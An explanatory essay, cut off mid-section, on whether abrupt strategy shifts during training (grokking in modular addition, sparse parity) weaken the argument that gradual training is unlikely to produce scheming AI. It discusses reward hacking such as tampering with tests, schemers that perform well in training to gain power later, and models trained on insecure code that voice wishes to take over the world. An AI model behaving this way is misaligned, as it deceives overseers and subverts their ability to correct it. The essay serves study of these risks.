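# Sudden strategy shifts during AI training and the limits of path-dependence reassurance

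## The argument that training stays near its starting point

The path-dependence reassurance is an argument in AI safety that training is unlikely to produce certain dangerous strategies in an AI system. Developers build a system such as a chatbot by taking a model that has learned to predict text and adjusting it many thousands of times, each time slightly and in a direction that improves its score. According to the argument, the dangerous strategies improve the score only once many parts are in place, and a series of small improvements cannot assemble parts that are useless on their own.

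Yet a model sometimes shows little change for most of a training run and then, within a short stretch, begins to solve its task in a different way. Occasionally the new method is a cheat. Whether such shifts weaken the reassurance depends on what changed and how, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output is. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of those rates of change and η is a small step size. Practitioners usually estimate this list from a random batch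 of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The list describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights, so the update does not take into account whether a much better model lies far away.

Training a chatbot starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, web pages, code and conversations. Supervised fine-tuning then continues gradient descent on example answers that the developers want the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program, a person or another model gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable.

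One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model produces a group of rollouts for each task, and GRPO scores each rollout as A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If one of sixteen attempts at a programming problem passes and gets a reward of 1, while the other fifteen get 0, the successful attempt has an A of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update strongly favours the rare success. If all sixteen fail, every A is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. A strategy that the model never tries therefore gets no direct reinforcement, and one that it tries once in a thousand attempts appears in about 1.6 percent of groups of sixteen. The original method also limits how far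 a single update can move the probabilities and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, though many later runs drop the penalty.

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward through a flaw in how developers compute it, without doing the intended task. For example, a model that should write a working program might instead tamper with the tests that check it. Scheming is stranger and more worrying. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the word for a model that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. According to Carlsmith, such a model needs situational awareness, which means understanding that it is a model in training and how the training works. It also needs a goal that reaches beyond the episode, the period over which training puts pressure on its behaviour. Finally, it has to conclude that scoring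 well now will bring it power to use for that goal afterwards. Reading the rollouts may expose a reward hack but not a schemer, whose rollouts look like those of an honest model.

### The reassurance step by step

1. Each update changes the weights slightly, in a direction that improves the score from where the model now stands.
2. The starting point is a pretrained model that simulates human-like characters, and the assistant it plays is a fairly benign one.
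3. Training can therefore reach a new strategy only where a chain of small changes leads to it and each change pays.
4. Scheming pays only when awareness, a far-reaching goal and the reasoning that connects them are all present.
5. So training is unlikely to reach scheming.

This argument combines two claims, either of which can be false while the other is true. The reachability claim is that training finds only strategies connected to the starting point by steps that each increase reward. The persistence claim is that traits formed early in training survive later training. The reassurance needs both. Suppose that training starts from a decent assistant and every step increases reward, but the steps gradually overwrite whatever made the assistant decent. The reachability claim would be true of that run, but it would not be reassuring. Persistence would also preserve bad traits that form early,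 just as it would good ones.

Small training steps can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, so a sudden jump does not refute the argument. Consider a toy model that chooses between an old strategy with a reward of 0 and a new one with a reward of 1. A single weight z sets the probability p of the new strategy through the S-shaped logistic function. Following the gradient of expected reward moves z at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and so moves p at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Going from 0.1 percent to 1 percent then takes about 900 units of time, going from 1 to 10 percent takes about 95, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 27. Every step is small and increases expected reward, but a plot of p over the run would show a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

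### Path dependence and its ambiguities

The reassurance takes its name from path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details and dynamics of its training. When path dependence is high, the finished model depends on the order and details of training as well as on the data and the objective. At the high extreme, the circuits (parts of the network that carry out some piece of the computation) that form early decide the outcome and later training never deletes them, so an inspection halfway through would tell developers a good deal about the finished model. At the low extreme, similar runs all produce the same result whatever happened along the way, and late training routinely replaces clumsy old circuits with better ones.

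In one of their diagrams, an early feature A leads to a feature C, another early feature B leads to D, and C and D exclude each other. If C is associated with accepting human correction and D with deception, a check in the second-to-last phase shows which kind of model training will produce. Another diagram seems to begin with the same kind of fork, but a further component, E, forms late and destroys both C and D. Any safety property that depended on C then disappears near the end of training, after looking stable until that point.

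Hebbar and Hubinger raised two possibilities for E. One is general-purpose circuitry that develops late and wipes out earlier circuits because it handles more cases per parameter. The other is a transition like grokking, a sudden rise in performance long after progress seemed to have stopped, which could also clear away early circuits. They stayed mostly agnostic about which kind of world we live in.

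Carlsmith was wary of the notion of path dependence, a name Hebbar and Hubinger had given to many properties on the unproven guess that they go together. Carlsmith separated some of these properties, asking whether a different random initialisation would change the result, whether a slightly different training procedure would, and whether having to build a model piece by piece prevents training from reaching some results it could have reached by skipping straight to the end. The reachability claim concerns only the last question, so evidence that reruns of the same training produce different models, as is common in reinforcement learning, does not affect it.

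There is some evidence against this argument. Chris Mingard and collaborators compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until a set performs well. In the settings they studied, the two methods favoured roughly the same models. If that held everywhere, the fact that training is incremental would not affect where it ends. Carlsmith counted this as weak evidence and guessed that the path does matter. But he also thought that scheming is more likely if it does. Schemers have to spend effort on extra reasoning, so he expected them to lose in a direct comparison of finished models. Their best chance is to form early and get locked in by the same persistence that was supposed to protect a benign start.

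In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger was even more pessimistic. By "deceptive alignment" he means roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. He assumed training so demanding that a model must fully understand what its trainers want, and asked what kind of model would result under each extreme.

Hubinger first compared the routes training could take if path dependence is high. Training could perfect the model's own goals, make the model aim at whatever its trainers want, or extend its rough goals into long-term ones, after which it would behave well on purpose to get through training. He judged this last route the shortest. He then compared finished models, for the case where path dependence is low. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, since almost any long-term goal will do, but it runs slower because it has more to work out. He expected the advantage of simplicity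 to outweigh the disadvantage in speed. His best guess was that training leads to deception by default in both cases.

High path dependence is reassuring only if the route to scheming includes a stretch where no small change to the model increases reward.

### Gold coins and the missing steps

Hubinger's own example illustrates the gap. An agent learns to collect gold coins in a game and cares about the coins in the current episode. Its idea of a gold coin is slightly wrong, so it loses some reward. If it is changed to care about gold coins for all time, and it understands its training, it can work out that it will get the most coins in the long run by doing exactly what the trainers want for now and going after its coins later. Its training score then jumps. Hubinger called this change a short and simple modification.

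Carlsmith developed this idea into what he called the "nearest max-reward goal" story. In this story, a model probably has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward by the time it becomes aware of its situation. By then it also knows everything it needs to game its training. Gradient descent then makes the model a schemer, because that is the easiest way to bring it to maximum reward.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a schemer-like goal is the easiest one for training to reach. Training could instead correct the model's goal or make the model simply want reward. Carlsmith's answer is that schemer-like goals are so common that one of them is probably the closest. In his analogy, where Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one, the restaurant closest to any given house is probably Chinese. He also saw considerations on the other side. Earlier training has already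 pushed the model toward the rewarded goal, so an agent that wants round gold things needs only a small change to want gold coins. And a model's motivation may be less like a single goal than a tangle of habits and local rules, all of them about the current episode. Redirecting the whole tangle toward the distant future looks like a much bigger change than nudging it toward something nearby that scores better.

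All of this assumes that gradient descent can make the change, which Carlsmith questioned in his objection from incrementalism. Gradient descent follows the change in reward that comes from tiny changes to the weights, rather than jumping to the nearest good goal. If the coin-collector's time horizon lengthens slightly, but the agent will still be in training when the extra time runs out, scheming gains it nothing and the reward does not rise. Removing the time limit might raise the reward a lot, but that is not obviously a tiny change. Carlsmith compared this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. There doesn't seem to be a tiny change to his synapses that would make him devoted to the far future.

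This is the best argument for the reachability claim, but its author declined to rely on it. It is hard to judge by intuition whether a path of small improvements connects two points in a space with a vast number of dimensions. People have also claimed that no such path could have produced the eye. Such paths may be common in high-dimensional spaces, and that may be part of why gradient descent works so well.

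Carlsmith sketched a possible example in which a long-term curiosity drive arises as one drive among many and starts to motivate a small amount of schemer-like thinking. Once that thinking works, training can divert more and more of the model's resources to it, with each diversion improving performance. As in the toy calculation above, training doesn't have to produce the strategy in one step if a trace of it already exists and can grow.

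Overall, he estimated about a 25 percent chance that a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat better than human level and trained by the standard methods of the time, would be scheming to a substantial degree. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, put the chance at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The essay mainly targets the inference from "most goals that score well are schemer-like" to "training will probably produce a schemer". It points out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. It cites a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems, although almost all the functions that fit those problems get other sums wrong. This is a fair objection to the counting argument, but Carlsmith replied beneath the essay that it left aside his two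 arguments about the path that training takes. One is the nearest max-reward goal story, and the other may be harder to answer by arguing that training stays near its starting point.

### Parts that arrive for their own reasons

The objection from incrementalism is persuasive if reward has to lead the model into scheming step by step. In Carlsmith's other story, the gradient never has to favor scheming. The model develops a long-term goal because that goal happens to go along with good performance, and it develops situational awareness because that is useful. Once the model has both, it begins scheming.

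Situational awareness looks quite likely because, as Hubinger argued, a model that acts in the world plans better if it knows what it is and what situation it is in. Long-term goals are less certain. Carlsmith thought the assumption that a suitably ambitious goal would arise on its own was among the weaker parts of the story, but he also expected developers to deliberately train models on long tasks.

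Defenders of the reassurance reply that scheming requires both long-term goals and situational awareness, and that training cannot favor either one for its contribution to scheming until the other is present. A gradient consists of partial derivatives, each of which records the effect of changing one thing while the rest stays fixed. A little more situational awareness does not make a model better at scheming if it has no long-term goals, and a slightly longer planning horizon does not help if it has no situational awareness.

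The reply also includes a claim about the order in which a model acquires concepts and goals. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits before it has any real goals. When fine-tuning starts to give it goals, the easiest way is to attach them to those concepts. If the model's concept of the ethical limits is faulty, it cannot use the difference between its own goal and the trainers' goal to deceive anyone, because it has only one concept for both. When the fault lowers its reward, the update improves the concept. By contrast, a model that wants paperclips and has a separate idea of what its trainers want could start deceiving them at once. On this view, a model is unlikely to develop a separate long-term goal before it understands the intended one, which is the dangerous order.

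Hubinger also expected a model's understanding of the world to develop ahead of its goals, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the model would know more about what its trainers want than its behaviour makes use of, and that deception would be the quickest way to close that gap. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to attach a goal to a concept the model already has. Hubinger thought it was hard because the goal could attach to many slightly wrong things instead, much as a duckling may imprint on the first thing it sees rather than its mother. Carlsmith said he did not really understand why the path to an honest model had to be so long. The question is empirical, and argument alone has done little to settle it.

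In 2022, alignment researchers had a related dispute about reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it expects training to reward them. Reward-seeking is simpler than scheming and doesn't require a far-reaching goal, so it is a better test of how far local search can move from its starting point.

One side held that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. An agent rewarded for putting away trash has mostly been thinking about trash, so training strengthens those thoughts. If the agent has never acted for the sake of reward, training has no such motive to strengthen. The other side answered that choosing actions by their expected reward tends to score higher than just trying to do the task, and that gradient descent should come to favour it over time. They added that if gradient descent were too greedy and local to make that shift, it would be hard to explain how language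 models got from statistical associations between words to the meanings of words.

The comparison with language models is good but imperfect. In text prediction, every example supplies the right answer, and the gradient points toward it whether or not the model would have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it may never learn a behaviour it doesn't try. Pretraining can narrow this difference, because a model that has read a great deal about reinforcement learning may think about reward from the first step, which gives training something to strengthen. Whether training stays near its starting point therefore depends heavily on what the starting model already contains.

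### The starting point as a cast of characters

The current form of the premise about the start comes from three researchers at Anthropic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposed that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas: real people, fictional ones, AI systems from stories. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a chatbot will do, on this account, ask what sort of character would have said the things that training rewarded. (The behavioral selection model, a different approach, predicts a model's motives from which behaviour training selects.)

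The evidence for this is fairly good. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't require such wishes, but a person who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a nice person. When the request openly asks for insecure code, the same training examples no longer have this effect, presumably because complying doesn't suggest a bad character. There is also evidence from inside the network. In a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

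This only partly supports the reassurance. It gives a reason to think that the starting point is human-like and that training will reuse what is there before building something alien. But some of the personas already there are malicious. If switching between personas takes only a modest change in the weights, a model's weights can stay close to their starting point while its behaviour changes a great deal. In the insecure-code result, for example, training in one narrow skill changed the model's behaviour broadly.

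Marks and colleagues were also unsure how complete their account is, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral engine, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. At the other, the network has aims of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between personas according to what earns reward. That mechanism would then pursue something that no single persona wants.

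They noted that networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without a persona behind it. They expected that much more post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop. Post-training had already grown substantially during 2025, and they had not found that their model's predictions had become less accurate. Still, the premise about the starting point is likely to be weakest in the heavily trained systems that people worry about most.

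### Four questions to ask of a sudden shift

Arguments of this kind can go back and forth for a long time. Training runs in which a model suddenly changed strategy provide firmer evidence, as long as we ask the same questions about each run.

A network's reward, visible behaviour and internal structure can change at different times. A sudden jump in one may follow a long, steady change in another. In that case, the shift was gradual, but the chosen measurement did not show it until late.

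Checking whether a rewarded route led to the new strategy tests the reachability claim directly. If intermediate versions of the strategy already earned slightly more reward than the old one, the claim survives, however steep the curve. It is in doubt only if the model passed through a stretch of intermediate versions that earned no more than the old strategy.

Researchers can estimate how likely the new strategy was before training by sampling the starting model many times and counting how often the strategy appears. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a strategy appears once in a thousand attempts, the starting model already had it and training amplified it. If it never appears in a very large sample, the case is more serious, although the strategy may still have been too rare to show up in the sample.

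After a sudden shift, training may have erased the old strategy, left it intact but unused, or kept it running alongside the new one. The persistence claim depends on which of these happened, because a benign trait offers little protection if a short stretch of training late in a run can erase it.

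## Modular addition: a memorised answer gives way to an algorithm

Grokking is a good first case because it happens in networks small enough for researchers to analyse in detail. The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In arithmetic mod 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 is 3. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1.

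### The original experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of such operations. Each network had about 400,000 weights and received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, on division mod 97, they trained the network on a random half of the table, 4,656 of its 9,312 equations, and tested it on the other half.

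The network got nearly all of the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those equations right. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised the training half and learned nothing about division.

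The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. It was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. Near that lower limit, on a task about rearranging five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. On one polynomial task, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when the training set held 95 percent of the table.

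### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes once it has generalised. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition mod 113 from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs quickly and generalised after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

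The network does addition by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum on the clock.

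One frequency would be barely enough to identify the right answer, because the runner-up would score about 0.998 to the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong for the field. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. The loss fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything except the waves that the algorithm uses, which means the rest of the output was still making the predictions slightly worse long after the network had generalised.

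### Which part was sudden

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could search the training run for it before it had any visible effect, using two measurements. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those five frequencies removed. It is low when the network relies on memory, which doesn't need them, and rises as the network depends more on the algorithm. The run divided into three stages.

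| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the middle stage, the network shifted steadily from its memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm over 8,000 epochs, while both of the usual curves stayed flat. The sudden improvement came in the cleanup stage, when the algorithm was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, which adds noise that swamps the general solution on unfamiliar examples until the two become competitive.

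The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then much more sharply during cleanup, so something inside the network did speed up, and the jump was not just an illusion of measurement. But the new strategy had already been growing for most of the run when test performance jumped.

These measurements have limited use as a warning system. Nanda and colleagues could define them only after reverse-engineering the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

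### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Once the network has memorised the training questions, it answers them all correctly, so it's not obvious why further training should change anything. The usual explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers add to the loss. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. If two networks answer equally well, the one with smaller weights has a lower total, so training favours it.

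*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorising circuit has to store something for each training example, so it needs larger weights as examples are added, while the general circuit doesn't because it already gets the new examples right.

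A small calculation shows how this moves a network from one strategy to the other. Suppose a memorising part of strength m and a general part of strength g must together supply a fixed amount of confidence, so that m + g = 1, and the penalty is 10m² + g². The factor of 10 is arbitrary and represents the inefficiency of memorising. A network that only memorises (m = 1, g = 0) has a penalty of 10. Moving 0.01 from m to g lowers the penalty to about 9.80, and at m = 0.5 it is 2.75.

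Substituting g = 1 − m gives a penalty of 10m² + (1 − m)², whose slope is 22m − 2. The slope is positive for every m above 1/11, so every small transfer from memory to the general part lowers the penalty until m is about 0.09 and g about 0.91, and the network never has to get worse first. The reachability claim requires this kind of route, although a developer who watched only training accuracy would see no sign of it.

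The same example can produce a jump in test accuracy. If the memorising part puts strength m behind a wrong answer to each unfamiliar question, and the general part puts strength g behind the right one, the network answers every unfamiliar question wrongly while m is larger and correctly once g is larger. Test accuracy therefore jumps from 0 to 100 percent as m falls below 0.5, even though nothing special happens to the penalty at that point.

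The calculation doesn't explain the long delay, because if training followed that slope, the transfer would be fastest at the beginning. Varma and colleagues therefore also needed the network to learn the general circuit more slowly. In their simulation, the strength of each circuit is the product of two weights, u × v, so the benefit of raising either weight is proportional to the other. The general circuit starts with u at zero and v tiny, so it grows very slowly at first and then faster and faster.

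This product resembles how defenders of the reassurance describe scheming, where awareness and a far-reaching goal are each useless without the other. If u and v both start at exactly zero, neither ever changes. If either has even a trace of strength, training eventually produces the combination. So the need for two parts protects against a strategy only if both are completely absent. Modular addition doesn't show whether awareness and goals combine as smoothly as two multiplied numbers.

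### What happens to the old strategy

In the worked example, m settles at 1/11, so the memorising part never quite disappears. Varma and colleagues showed that the less efficient circuit can keep a small share or go to zero, depending on how the penalty is assumed to grow with a circuit's strength.

Their theory also made a prediction that nobody had tested. If memorising becomes more efficient as the dataset shrinks, there should be a critical size below which it is the more efficient strategy, and a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a dataset below that size. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued on a subset of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As the theory had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference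 to the size at which this happened.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than that, and at least six ended up with a lasting mixture of the two strategies and middling test accuracy. The theory had not guaranteed that any would.

Ungrokking is evidence against the persistence claim, because it shows that a strategy in these networks survives only as long as the current objective favours it. The network had fully learned the general algorithm, which worked perfectly, and no example in the later training contradicted it. The network still lost the algorithm once a smaller dataset made memorising more efficient. The memorised solution had not lasted either, even though the network learned it first.

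Varma and colleagues acknowledged that the explanation doesn't account for grokking without weight decay, which sometimes happens. According to an exchange appended to *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, grokking stops when weight decay is off, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues did need weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues switched it off for their famous division run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a built-in preference like the one weight decay creates, but weaker. That would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets smaller. This is a plausible guess, but the rewarded route is much better established for the runs with weight decay than for the division run.

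### Whether the path mattered

Hubinger cited grokking in his talk as evidence for low path dependence. After a very long period of other behaviour, the network converges on the exact algorithm, so he called the end point "overdetermined". Hebbar and Hubinger raised this kind of late transition, which clears away circuits, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*.

These networks' behaviour fits that reading. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network from five random starting points, and it grokked every time. Ungrokking also fits, since what the network ends up doing depends more on its current data than on its history.

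The algorithm that networks learn is less uniform. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the training settings or the starting weights can lead networks to learn qualitatively different ways of adding. Some use the rotation method described above, some use a procedure the researchers named the Pizza algorithm, and some run several procedures in parallel. Even networks that use rotation differ in their frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats this as a kind of lottery, in which the random starting weights give certain frequencies a head start. That head start is the nearest equivalent to a new strategy's likelihood under a pretrained model, since these networks have no pretrained model to sample from.

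*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the path more directly by comparing networks that had grokked with networks that had learned steadily, on two tasks. Both kinds learned the same features, so the path apparently did not change the solution, but it could greatly change how efficiently the network encoded those features. In one regime of steady training, the researchers could compress the network five times as far as a grokked one.

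A bigger problem for Hubinger's reading is that each sum has only one right answer. Any network that generalises perfectly on addition mod 113 must give the same 12,769 answers, whichever algorithm it uses, so it isn't surprising that runs agree. An honest assistant and a schemer, by contrast, may behave identically throughout training and differ only afterwards, so grokking provides little evidence about which of the two training would favour.

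Others have used the delay to argue against treating training as sampling from a prior, the view that Mingard's comparison with randomly drawn weights supports. If training amounted to drawing random networks until one fitted the data, a network would not memorise for 100,000 steps and then switch for good. If the general solution were more probable than the memorised one, random draws should usually find it first, without a long period of memorisation. If it were less probable, continued drawing might occasionally find it but would soon return to memorising.

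This argument correctly describes the path training takes, but it doesn't establish where training ends up. Mingard and colleagues reported measurable differences between the two methods, and a slow process can still reach the result a prior predicts. But real training runs end when developers stop them. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* includes this possibility in its diagram of high path dependence, where a grokking-like path may connect two apparent end states but training stops before the model takes it. A division network stopped at step 50,000 would be an example.

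Some networks may never make the switch. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a model with 10.6 million weights that trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It solved about 98 percent of problems of the kinds it had trained on and none of the held-out kind, with no sign of a late recovery. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, found that the range of model sizes that grok consistently shrinks as the modulus grows. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs. Because the end point depends this much on model size, data and training time, it is overdetermined only within a fairly narrow range of conditions.

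### Delayed generalisation in language models

Outside arithmetic the effect is usually weaker. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on images, film reviews and molecules, but only with a somewhat non-standard setup, and the delays were less dramatic. Varma and colleagues' explanation gives a reason to expect this, because it requires an efficient general strategy, an inefficient memorising one and nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and much else, using many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, so one would expect many small transitions at different times.

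This is awkward to test in pretraining because the model trains on most of its text about once, and there is no table with half its entries held out for testing. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

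They found no single moment at which the model generalised. But when they matched groups of training passages with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. They called this local grokking.

OLMoE sends each input through a selection of smaller subnetworks, called experts, so researchers could watch some of the internal change. As the model memorised passages, their routes through the experts diverged. Later, after the loss had flattened, the routes of related passages became more alike, except in the final layer. This looks like the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured. Two measures of the routing tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations above 0.92 in absolute value in every domain. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because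 they come from at most ten versions of one model, all from a period when accuracy was already rising, and any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate.

"Memorised" also means something weaker here than it does for the division table. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, in a single pass through the training data, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has seen it. Low loss then reflects what the model learned from other text, which is already a form of generalisation.

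Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, objected that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. They built something closer to a held-out set. They tested whether their models, with 35 to 130 million weights, gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as a sentence with "this sketch" rather than "this sketches". They then searched the pretraining text for exact matches of the key phrase from either sentence.

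Across five grammatical patterns, the three main training runs reached 80 percent accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the phrases that had appeared than on the others. Random divisions of the examples into groups of the same sizes generally did not reproduce this gap. The lag is real but modest. The researchers started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and found six suitable for the test, one of which showed no lag. Phrases that appear word for word in web text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier, and the random divisions do not control for that. Also, a model that has never seen "this sketch" has certainly seen "this" before other singular nouns.

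These results therefore only partly resemble the original grokking result. Both studies found that performance on new cases can improve after performance on familiar ones, and that the timing of this improvement cannot be seen in the overall training loss. But Muckatira and colleagues measured a gap of a few hundred steps, whereas Power and colleagues saw one of hundreds of thousands, and in OLMoE different abilities improved at different times. Neither study identified a memorising circuit and watched the model remove it. That removal is the part of grokking that would matter most for a safety property that formed early in training.

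## Sparse parity: progress that the loss curve does not show

In modular addition, each small shift from memorization to the general algorithm lowered the penalty on large weights, so training rewarded every step of the change. The reassurance depends on a harder kind of case, in which the parts of a new strategy are useless until all of them are in place. The clearest example is the sparse parity task.

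The input is a string of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A hidden set of k of these bits determines the label, which is "odd" if their sum is odd and "even" otherwise. The network has to learn to predict the label from labelled examples, without being told which bits matter.

Suppose the hidden set is bits 4, 17 and 31, and a network has learned only that 4 and 17 matter. It can add those two, but bit 31 is random and reverses the answer half the time, so the network's predictions are right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A guess with two right bits and one wrong one also does no better than a guess with three wrong ones, so a learner that tests one set after another gets no signal that it is close.

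With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and 15,890,700 possible sets of six. In either case, a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set, and it can be found quickly with ordinary algebra if the labels contain no errors. The task is hard only for methods, such as gradient descent, that learn from average effects over many examples.

### A long plateau and a sudden solution

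In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, using fresh random examples at every step so that memorising would not help. They tried 10, 20 and 30 inputs with two, three or four relevant bits. For every combination, each of their 15 main network designs solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, given a suitable learning rate. In most designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped rapidly to zero.

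Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to reject the explanation that the weights change at random until they happen to reach the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any other, but none of their million runs of one setup finished near the start. Retraining from the same initial weights on different examples took about the same time, so the delay depended mostly on those weights. A random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons, but widening the network to as many as three million neurons brought no such speed-up.

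The networks had not learned the algebraic shortcut either. That shortcut fails when labels contain errors, yet some networks still found the right three bits out of 50 when 49 percent of the training labels were flipped at random.

### The Fourier gap

A gradient can point to the right bits even though no partial guess predicts anything, because an untrained network's output correlates very slightly with a huge number of sets of bits at once, including the right one. The network doesn't start with a guess about one particular set.

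To see how this works, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the k relevant bits. Take a single neuron that gives every input a weight of 1 and switches on when the inputs sum to more than zero. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of

label × (bit i) × (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off).

If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, since both 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are 1. That leaves the correlation between the neuron and a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. The neuron correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradient is larger for the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap, because mathematicians call such correlations Fourier coefficients.

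For 51 inputs and four relevant bits, the exact formula gives a gradient of about 0.0011 for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. A single example can shift the estimate by as much as 1 in either direction, so it takes roughly 400,000 examples to reduce the noise to the size of a relevant bit's gradient. With six relevant bits, that gradient falls to about 0.00007 and the number of examples rises to more than 90 million.

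Barak and colleagues proved that this mechanism works for a particular kind of starting weights and very large batches. Their experiments also succeeded in many settings that the proof doesn't cover, including training on one example at a time. For these settings, they could measure the gap only numerically and in small cases, where it was usually of similar size.

### Why the curve bends so late

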